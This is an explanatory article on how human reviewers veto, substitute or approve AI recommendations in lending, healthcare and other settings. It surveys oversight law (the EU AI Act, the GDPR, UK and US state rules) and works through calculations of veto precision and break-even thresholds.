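# Veto, Substitution and Approval with Reasons: How Human Reviewers Act on AI Recommendations and What It Does to Outcomes

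## What can a reviewer do with an AI recommendation?

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions. A lender's software recommends refusing an application, a court's risk tool recommends release before trial, and a warehouse system recommends ordering more stock. The reviewer, a person with authority over the case, then follows the recommendation or departs from it. Organisations usually have reviewers because people may catch errors the system makes. Whether they do depends partly on their judgement and partly on which responses the system allows and what each response leads to.

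A recommendation adds a suggested decision to a prediction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the economist Alex Albright's four arrangements for making decisions: people decide without any algorithmic information, people receive predictions, people receive predictions and recommendations, or a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome. Lending often follows the third arrangement. An algorithm estimates how likely an applicant is to default, the firm's policy recommends denial if the risk is too high, and an employee makes the final decision. The employee can therefore disagree with the estimate, or accept the estimate but disagree with the policy.

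### Four responses to one loan application

A *veto* blocks the recommendation without replacing it, and a preset default determines what happens instead. In a *substitution*, the reviewer also supplies all or part of the replacement, so the outcome is their own decision. Both are *overrides*. A reviewer who agrees can give *plain approval*, which records only the acceptance, or *approval with reasons*, which adds a note on why the recommendation is right in this case.

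Suppose an applicant asks to borrow $20,000. A model estimates the risk of default at 18%, and the lender's policy is to recommend refusal above 15% (the figures are invented).

| Response | What the loan officer does | What happens to the application | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain approval | Accepts the refusal | The software sends a refusal | The recommendation, the officer's name, the time |
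| Approval with reasons | Accepts the refusal and writes that existing debts already take half the applicant's income | The software sends the same refusal | The same entries plus the reason |
| Veto | Blocks the refusal | The lender's default applies: a senior colleague takes over the case | The recommendation, the block and the default, but not what the officer would have lent |
| Substitution | Offers $12,000 instead | The applicant receives the smaller offer | The recommended decision and the officer's decision, side by side |

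The applicant gets the same letter after either kind of approval. The difference lies in the log, and possibly in how carefully the officer reads the file when she knows she has to write something. Plain approval is nearly useless to an auditor, because an officer who spent twenty minutes on the case and one who spent two seconds leave the same entry. (A lender can demand reasons for overrides as well. What is distinctive about approval with reasons is that agreement needs a justification too.)

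None of these entries shows whether the officer was right, which depends on whether the applicant would have repaid. McKay points out that lenders discover bad loans but never discover which refused applicants would have repaid. This problem, called *selective labels*, makes it harder to measure veto precision, the share of vetoed recommendations that were wrong.

Two lenders could buy software with these four buttons and end up with very different systems. The systems may differ in what happens after a veto, what happens when the officer doesn't respond, and whether she judges the application before or after she sees the recommendation.

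### What follows a veto

A veto can restore the old state, trigger a fixed default, send the case to a second reviewer, or send it back to the AI system for another attempt. Which of these happens matters a great deal to the loan applicant. If the veto restores the old state, she still has no loan, which is about where the refusal would have left her. If the lender's default is to grant any application whose refusal an officer blocks, the veto approves her loan. If the case goes to a second reviewer, the veto is in effect a request for another opinion.

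Having the system try again makes sense mainly when something has changed since its first attempt. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes a user rejecting the output and automated decision-making resuming once new information arrives or a deadline passes. Herrmann also suggests that the system could respond to a rejection by prompting the user to propose changes to the data or rules. A loan officer might then enter the applicant's recent pay rise and run the model again.

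When there are only two options, vetoing one can have the same effect as substituting the other. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, gives the example of a moderator who checks whether software was right to flag a message in an online forum. If the moderator rejects the flag, the message is left unflagged. The survey accordingly defines oversight formally as a choice between accepting and rejecting, but elsewhere it describes the human as rejecting a prediction "in favor of their own". In the moderation example, the outcome is the same under either description. This is true only when the default after a veto is the other option. If a loan officer blocks a refusal and the file goes to a senior colleague, the loan has not yet been granted.

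Veto and substitution differ when a case has more than two possible decisions. A veto removes one of *k* options and leaves *k* − 1, so it settles the case only when *k* = 2. The difference is greater when the decision is a quantity. Herrmann gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder a product, where a person must be able to adjust the timing or the amount before the order goes out. If the system recommends 500 crates and the manager thinks 300 would do, she can substitute 300, whereas a veto may leave her with none, which could be worse than 500. Vetoing a wrong recommendation can therefore do harm, so the manager needs to know whether the default is better before she blocks an order. To substitute well, she also has to find a better number herself.

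The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, doesn't reflect how much a reviewer changes a recommended quantity. A cut from 500 crates to 490 and a cut from 500 to zero each count as one override.

### What follows silence

Engineers thought about silent operators long before machine learning. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed what became known as *levels of automation*. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the scale in Sheridan's simplified version of 1992, which runs roughly as follows:

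1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
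8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4. It issues instructions, such as to climb, which pilots should begin following within five seconds. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, and pilots may disregard its advice when they are sure it is wrong. Because a person at level 4 has to carry out the decision, they can substitute a different one. Levels 5 and 6, as worded, allow the person only to accept or reject the recommendation, and no level is specifically for substitution.

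A loan officer who is at her desk has much the same power at levels 5 and 6. If she is off sick for a week, applications pile up at level 5, while at level 6 refusals go out that nobody has reviewed. A lender that logs those refusals as approved recommendations is making a mistake, because no one approved them, and doing so also lowers its measured override rate.

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, defines two terms that closely match the two levels. Under *management by consent*, the automation works toward goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's consent before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it, and Billings knew of no earlier case of this in aircraft automation. Under *management by exception*, the automation performs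 every action the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems of the time could conduct an entire flight this way.

Billings leaned towards consent because it keeps pilots involved and lets them step in before an action they think inappropriate. The report recommends considering it for the "smart" decision-making systems then expected, which Billings thought would need a long period of close monitoring. But Billings warns that consent has to be informed, and that researchers did not yet know how to stop it from becoming "perfunctory". Making people press more buttons is not an obvious remedy. Billings writes that pilots resent tasks that exist only to prove they are present, and find ways around them.

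Later experiments supported this worry. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots had the formal power to refuse the proposed action, but they often let it go ahead because they missed the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the fault was in the implementation.

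Management by exception can also make it hard to decide when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods presented air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers with incidents from a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Intervening early seemed attractive, but it was hard to justify because it reduced airspace capacity, and hard to carry out given the controllers' workload. Intervening late was no easier. Both studies concern flight automation rather than statistical AI, so they show that these problems can arise but give little indication of how often a loan officer or a nurse would face them.

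The same choice appears in current software for AI agents, programs that act on their own. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a software vendor's product guide, advises customers to put effectively irreversible actions, such as an email to a customer or a command to a production line, in a "controlled lane". It adds that this lane "only works if someone responds". An agent that needs approval at three in the morning may have to wait until somebody arrives.

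### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

Punzi and colleagues write the reviewer's task as a function:

$$\rho_H: X \times Y_M \times Z \to \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

Here $X$ is the data on the case, $Y_M$ is the machine's output, and $Z$ is what the human contributes. Because $Y_M$ is an input, the reviewer in this formula judges after seeing the machine's output. A lender could reverse the order by having the officer record her own decision on the application before she sees the recommendation. The log would then contain a human judgement that the machine had not influenced, and it would show when she changed her mind. But she would have to work through every file in full, which would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

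$Z$ is the main reason to expect a reviewer to add anything. In Punzi and colleagues' survey, it covers human expertise in general, which may overlap with what the machine has. The most important part for overrides is *private information*, facts about the case that the reviewer has and the AI system lacks. For example, the loan officer may have a letter from the applicant's new employer that arrived after the model's data were last updated. A reviewer with no private information can still improve on the system, but only by interpreting the same facts better.

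The main reason to worry about judging afterwards is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Billings describes two accidents, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, in which the crews apparently did not check their aircraft's configuration before take-off and the automatic warning did not sound. Such warnings were introduced as a backup, but after working reliably for a long time they had become the first line of defence. Billings cautiously suggests that this may have changed how the crews behaved.

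Inattention only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviews research in which pilots checked the instruments they expected to change and overlooked the others. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

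Frequent acceptance is not by itself evidence of bias. Herrmann, following Okamura and Yamada, defines over-trust as trust that exceeds the system's reliability, and under-trust as trust that falls short of it. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who accepts 99 of those 100 recommendations may have rejected the one that was incorrect, or may have accepted it and rejected a correct one.

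### Other ways to divide the responses

Herrmann's chapter gives a longer list of six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they demand. For decisions on individual cases, the user at level 1 rejects the output and lets decision-making resume later. At level 2 the user rejects or modifies the decision in the current case. At level 3 the user changes data, thresholds or rules for that case, and at level 4 makes such changes as an experiment. Level 5 interventions apply to certain types of future case, and level 6 interventions cover several cases that affect one another. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them on users.

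Level 1 is a veto with a particular default, while level 2 combines veto and substitution. The higher levels include actions that the loan table leaves out. For example, an officer who corrects the applicant's income and reruns the model may get a recommendation to lend, which she then approves. Unless the log keeps the original recommendation, her override will look like an approval. The taxonomy omits approval with reasons because a reviewer who agrees is not intervening.

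A reviewer who vetoes a recommendation does not necessarily believe it is wrong. Herrmann gives the example of a plant operator who is warned that a pump needs replacing. She deliberately ignores the warning, with a spare pump ready, because she wants to learn whether the prediction is accurate.

Researchers still disagree about how useful such schemes are. Shneiderman (2020) proposes treating human control and automation as two dimensions, rather than as opposite ends of one scale as the ten levels do, so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that frameworks of levels are useful at all for designing highly automated systems. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* responds to the common complaint that the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance by noting that the scale was never intended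 to guide design.

The division into veto, substitution and approval with reasons is a working tool, not an official standard. Actual products blur these categories. A "reject" button may end the matter, let the reviewer enter their own decision, or run the model again, so two companies that report the same number of rejections may be counting different acts. Legal rules on human oversight also have their own wording for what a reviewer must be able to do.

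## What does the law require of human reviewers?

The main legal rules on human review concern what powers a reviewer has and how seriously she uses them. None requires her overrides to be right at a given rate, and several do not specify whether the power to veto is enough or she must also be able to substitute her own decision.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including many that organisations use in lending, hiring and policing. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 14* covers human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who do this must be able to:

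1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth item covers individual recommendations. A loan officer who disregards a recommended refusal decides the application as if the software had produced nothing, and one who reverses it may be undoing a refusal already sent. Both go further than a veto, because the officer decides the case herself. But the item joins its verbs with "or", so a lender could argue that it is enough to have a button that blocks the refusal and passes the file to a colleague. The duty does not apply yet, so no court has had to settle this.

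The second item requires a provider only to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, which it might do with training material or an on-screen warning. The provider does not have to show that reviewers who have read the warning catch more errors.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them holds a veto. Suppose two reviewers would each reject 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would stop 84% of false matches (1 − 0.4²) but also lose 19% of true ones (1 − 0.9²). In practice, two people looking at the same blurry image will probably make some of the same mistakes, which would bring both figures closer to those for one reviewer. EU or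 national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months.

The required contents of those logs are less clear. *Article 12* requires systems to record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. These are the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even this list does not include the reviewers' reasons. The aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act, advises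 developers to work out the necessary data from their own risk assessment, because the Act gives no specific guidance. A lender might reasonably conclude that it must log overrides to monitor its system, but Article 12 does not explicitly require this.

The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems put on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using older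 scoring software for years without the Article 14 controls.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

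A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a person in it, so it matters how much that person has to do. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 call for more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, which suggests a power to substitute a different one.

*Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a process split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

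The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would lack the information to do so. The Court of Justice agreed. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

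A process can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off at the end. The ruling set no override rate that would be enough to take it outside the article. To show that its officers really decide, a lender would need evidence of what they considered, not just a log of plain approvals.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

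The Act does not require a veto, a substitution or reasons before a decision takes effect. It relaxes the older rule, so organisations that offer safeguards may fully automate significant decisions more freely than under the EU's version, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. A UK lender could therefore refuse an application automatically and bring in a reviewer only when the applicant complains. That reviewer would need the power to substitute a new decision, or contesting the old one would achieve little.

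### Denials of care by American insurers

Some US states regulate how health insurers refuse to pay for care. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorisation based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

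For these denials, the law has roughly the effect described in the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), which says it prohibits insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. But the enacted text never mentions AI, and the Arizona Legislature dropped an express ban on AI denials that was in an earlier version. The final wording covers a nurse's recommendation as much as a program's, and an insurer may still use AI to recommend denials if the director reaches her own judgement. The law guards only against mistaken denials, since an insurer can approve care with no human review.

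Arizona comes closest to requiring approval with reasons. According to the Arizona Legislature's (2025) summary of House Bill 2175, existing law requires the medical director to put a direct denial of prior authorisation in writing, explain it and sign it. So if software recommends a denial and the director agrees, the director must still explain it. The bill itself adds no duty to give reasons.

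California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history.

### Guidance on making oversight work

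The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more practical guidance. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) discusses twelve false assumptions. Two are about the technology: that a system will operate only in expected conditions, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and systems interact:

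- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a process with a human supervisor is not automated;
- operators have the authority to decide;
- humans and machines work better in combination;
- operators have suitable means to override;
- transparency and explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

The remaining three are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

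The assumptions about authority and means matter most directly for veto and substitution. One of the EDPS's examples is a profiling algorithm that Poland's public employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories for different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the category in the software, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Inspecting only the software would not have revealed these obstacles.

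The EDPS therefore recommends a presumption of automation, under which an organisation should treat a system as if it were acting on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, though the EDPS does not present the recommendation as an interpretation of the law.

In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. These are the items that concern overrides, reasons and logs:

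| Subject | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Override powers | A task description that explicitly allows overrides; controls that are easy to reach; authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal |
| Reasons | A plain-language summary of the system's logic, or of its reasoning in each case; evidence that traces every decision to its grounds and justification |
| Logs | A record and analysis of every override; rates of agreement and disagreement between operators; audits of a sample of decisions, such as 10%, with different kinds of outcome |

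The justification requirement applies to every decision, including those where the reviewer agreed with the AI. This is close to approval with reasons, except that the reviewer doesn't necessarily have to write the justification herself.

The checklist also suggests measuring error detection and override frequency, and planting artificial anomalies to see how quickly and accurately operators respond. It contains no targets for these measures. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until its developers fix it. A high override rate may therefore be a reason to withdraw the system, even if the reviewers are doing well.

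### Whether the power to stop is enough

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reviewer who can only stop a system falls short of what European law requires. It treats the reviewer as an *oracle*, a term from computability theory for an outside source that a program can consult. A consultation is a *real query* only if the reviewer's answer can change which outputs are possible, and stopping the program does not count.

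This gives three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner. In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries and presents one route, which the driver accepts or rejects. In *endpoint action*, it makes one real query, at the end, when it asks the driver to choose among several routes. In *involved interaction*, it consults the driver repeatedly, on questions ranging from when to travel to how many stops to make.

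Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring cannot be "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, because the person has no influence on the output. They would like the law to require involved interaction, which lets the reviewer see and affect which factors enter the decision. They accept, however, that the more often a person and a program exchange information, the harder it becomes to establish whose choice caused a bad outcome.

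I would not dismiss the veto so quickly.

Stopping a program has no effect on its output in the formal sense used by Chiodo and colleagues, but a blocked denial of care may be all that matters to a patient. Article 14 also lists a stop button among the required powers. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person only needs to recognise an error to abort a task, but must be about as capable as the machine to correct it. Stronger arrangements can also fail, and they classify the lenders' use of SCHUFA scores as a weak endpoint action that slipped back into trivial monitoring.

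With that dispute in mind, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Mode it requires | Record of the reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | At least a veto; substitution on the stricter reading | Not specified |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Approval by two people, each with a veto | Who verified the match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Substitution, if the company relies on a reviewer to stay outside the article | Not specified in the article |
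| UK Act of 2025 | None beforehand; human intervention on request | Not specified in the test |
| Arizona | A veto over denials | Signed reasons for refusing advance authorisation |
| California | The professional's own decision on medical necessity | Not specified in the AI provision |
| EDPS checklist (voluntary) | Power to override and to halt the system | Every override |

No rule in the table sets a figure for veto precision or catch rate. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy only of the AI system. A reviewer could have all the powers, training and support that Articles 14 and 26 require and still be wrong in every override.

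The EDPS comes closest to setting a test of outcomes. It defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, so a reviewer who makes decisions worse isn't providing it, however much authority she has. But the definition isn't binding, and an organisation could apply it only if it knew which overrides were right.

### The case against oversight mandates

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies, which restricted solely automated decisions, emphasised human discretion, or required "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies then shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff and legitimise flawed systems, because an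 agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard.

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Correcting errors is arguably only part of a reviewer's job. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several other roles, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected and being accountable. A refused applicant may want somebody to hear her side and answer for the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision fit this view.

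The appeal to accountability is weak when the reviewer had little real control. Chiodo and colleagues discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car first warned its human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, but investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Criminal and civil liability still fell on her. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone* because she absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

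Green's objection is weaker against contestation, because the applicant can bring facts that the system lacked. But contestation mainly supports a right of appeal to someone who can substitute a new decision. It is a much weaker reason to require a reviewer to approve every recommendation before it takes effect.

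## How is veto precision calculated, and what does it show?

To find out whether its reviewers' overrides are right, an organisation has to establish which recommendations were wrong and compare that with what the reviewers did. The resulting rates are simple to calculate but easy to misread, and a reviewer can do well on one of them while making decisions worse.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 100 of them are wrong. A veto switches the case to the other option. The reviewer vetoes half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones:

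| | Vetoed | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 50 (right vetoes) | 50 (missed errors) | 100 |
| Recommendation right | 90 (wrong vetoes) | 810 (right approvals) | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- *Veto precision* is the share of vetoed recommendations that were wrong: 50/140, or 36%.
- The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that she vetoes: 50/100, or 50%.
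- The *false-veto rate* is the share of right recommendations that she vetoes: 90/900, or 10%.

Without the reviewer, 900 decisions would have been right. She corrects 50 wrong decisions but overturns 90 right ones, which leaves 860 right, so she would have done better to approve everything. If her false-veto rate were 2%, she would make only 18 wrong vetoes. Her precision would then be 74% (50/68), and 932 decisions would be right.

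A false-veto rate of 10% may not sound high. It does so much damage here because there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false-veto rate, then

$$\text{veto precision} = \frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,f}$$

A reviewer who vetoed 140 recommendations at random would reject about 14 wrong ones and 126 right ones. Her precision would be 10%, the same as the AI's error rate, and only 788 decisions would be right. The reviewer in the table therefore picks out errors more than three times as well as chance, but she still does net harm. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al., 2023) makes the related point that reviewers whose overrides are unrelated to whether the AI is right can be expected to do better just by following it more often, even though they get no better at spotting its errors.

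Precision also changes when the AI changes. This is what happens to the better reviewer, who catches 50% of errors and vetoes 2% of right recommendations, as the AI's error rate falls:

| AI error rate | Right vetoes | Wrong vetoes | Veto precision | Right decisions without and with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 14 | 91% | 700 → 836 |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 74% | 900 → 932 |
| 1% | 5 | about 20 | 20% | 990 → 975 |

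She is equally skilled in every row. A software upgrade that left her fewer errors to find could lower her precision from 74% to 20%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that she had become careless. In practice her rates would probably shift too, since the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot.

### Other names for these rates

"Veto precision" has no settled definition. "Precision" comes from machine learning, where it means the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Medical statisticians call the same ratio *positive predictive value*. Hospital researchers often report the share of overrides that experts judged "appropriate" after rereading the records.

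*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures used in research on AI advice, defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice (a missed error) and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice (a wrong veto).

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) divides decisions into the same four groups as the table but expresses each group as a share of all decisions. In the example, "correct overriding" would be 5% and "wrong overriding" 9%. Anyone who compares studies has to check the denominator, because the same 50 correct vetoes are 5% of all decisions and 36% of all vetoes.

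Their notation does make it easy to see when a reviewer helps. The AI's accuracy is correct adherence plus wrong overriding, and the final accuracy is correct adherence plus correct overriding. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{correct overriding} - \text{wrong overriding}$$

With two options, then, a reviewer raises accuracy only if more than half of her vetoes are right.

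These measures assume that someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. Often no one can, because of selective labels or because experts disagree. Calculating precision requires checking only the vetoes, while calculating the catch rate requires checking approvals as well. In the example, 50 of the 860 approvals are missed errors, so an auditor who rechecked a random tenth of the approvals would expect to find only five.

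### Break-even precision

The 50% threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Let *b* be the gain from a right veto, *c* the cost of a wrong one, and *p* the veto precision. Vetoes do more good than harm if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even precision*. It is 50% when *b* and *c* are equal, and falls to 1/11, or about 9%, when *b* is ten times *c*. A pharmacist who blocks drug orders might face that second ratio, because a bad order may injure the patient and a wrongly blocked one causes a short delay. At those stakes, the reviewer with 36% precision does much more good than harm, because her 50 right vetoes gain 500 units and her 90 wrong ones lose 90.

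But at those stakes, vetoing 140 recommendations at random would also be slightly better than vetoing none, and vetoing all 1,000 would be better still. If vetoing everything is better than approving everything, the recommendations are badly matched to the stakes. The organisation should change the rule that turns predictions into recommendations before it judges its reviewers.

Break-even precision can differ sharply between two directions of override in the same job. In the earlier example of a $20,000 loan, the model puts the applicant's risk of default at 18%. Suppose the lender earns $3,000 if she repays and loses $17,000 if she defaults. An officer who vetoes a recommended refusal grants the loan, so the break-even precision is 17/20, or 85%. An officer who vetoes a recommended loan saves $17,000 if she would have defaulted and forgoes $3,000 if she would have repaid, so the break-even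 precision is only 3/20, or 15%.

So an officer whose vetoes of refusals were right four times out of five would be losing the lender money. If the model's estimate is correct, applicants with an 18% risk repay 82% of the time, and she could reach 82% precision by granting their loans at random. To do better than break even, she needs a reason to think a particular applicant is safer than the model estimates, such as private information about a new job. The lender should set a separate threshold for each direction of override, because a single precision figure would average two different tasks.

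The benefit of review also has to be weighed against the reviewer's time. With 74% veto precision, she adds 32 right decisions per 1,000 files. At ten minutes a file, each extra right decision takes more than five hours of work, which may be reasonable for a cancer diagnosis but far too much for a parking permit.

### When the replacement can also be wrong

In the example, a right veto always leads to a right decision because there is only one other option. A reviewer who substitutes her own choice among several options can correctly see that the recommendation is wrong and then choose something else that is also wrong. Let *q* be the share of her right overrides in which the replacement is right. The break-even condition becomes

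$$p > \frac{c}{q\,b + c}$$

The reviewer with 50 right overrides and 18 wrong ones has a precision of 74% regardless of how good her replacements are, but the number of right decisions depends on them. Assume that each case has only one right answer. If 60% of her replacements for wrong recommendations are right, she corrects 30 cases and spoils 18, so 912 decisions are right instead of 932. If only 30% are right, she corrects 15 and the total falls to 897, which is fewer than the AI gets right alone. An audit of substitutions therefore has to check whether the replacement was right as well as whether the AI was wrong.

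For quantities, a better measure is how far each number was from the right one. Suppose the warehouse system recommends 500 crates, the manager orders 300, and customers want 380. Her order is 80 crates short, while the system's would have been 120 over. If a missing crate costs the same as a surplus one, she has improved the decision. If a missing crate costs twice as much, her shortage costs as much as 160 surplus crates, so her override made the decision worse.

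When a veto triggers a default that is not the other option, *b* is the improvement from the wrong recommendation to that default. If the default is worse than the wrong recommendation, as when a veto leaves the warehouse with no crates, *b* is negative and no level of precision would justify the veto.

### Why the override rate settles so little

Override rates are easy to collect because no one has to determine who was right. Spanish police use VioGén, a tool that estimates the risk that a victim of partner violence will be attacked again, and officers reportedly keep its rating about 95% of the time. Like any high acceptance rate, this could reflect excellent or terrible oversight. If officers change 50 of 1,000 ratings, those 50 may have been the tool's only errors, or the tool may have made 200 errors, of which officers left at least 150 in place.

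The 95% figure limits how much the officers can change accuracy. Each override can correct or introduce at most one error, so a 5% override rate can raise or lower accuracy by at most five percentage points.

When overrides are common, the range is much wider. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. If people override exactly the wrong recommendations, every decision is right. If they override only right ones, accuracy is 33.3%. (The paper also gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for people who follow the AI 90% of the time, which appears to be a slip. By its own definitions the range should be 56.7% to 76.7%.)

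Reviewers may have a low override rate even if they often disagree with the system. Overrides were reportedly rare in Poland's profiling of jobseekers, where some managers discouraged or prohibited them. According to the EDPS, those managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and the way the system presented its results made it hard to assess whether they fitted the individual jobseeker. Advisers may have accepted many categories that they would otherwise have changed. Their few overrides could have been highly precise if they saved them for cases worth disputing with a manager, but the override rate doesn't measure precision.

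It is tempting to compare the acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists this among three tests for excessive reliance:

1. people accept suggestions more often than the system is right;
2. they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones;
3. they accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right suggestions when they would have been wrong alone.

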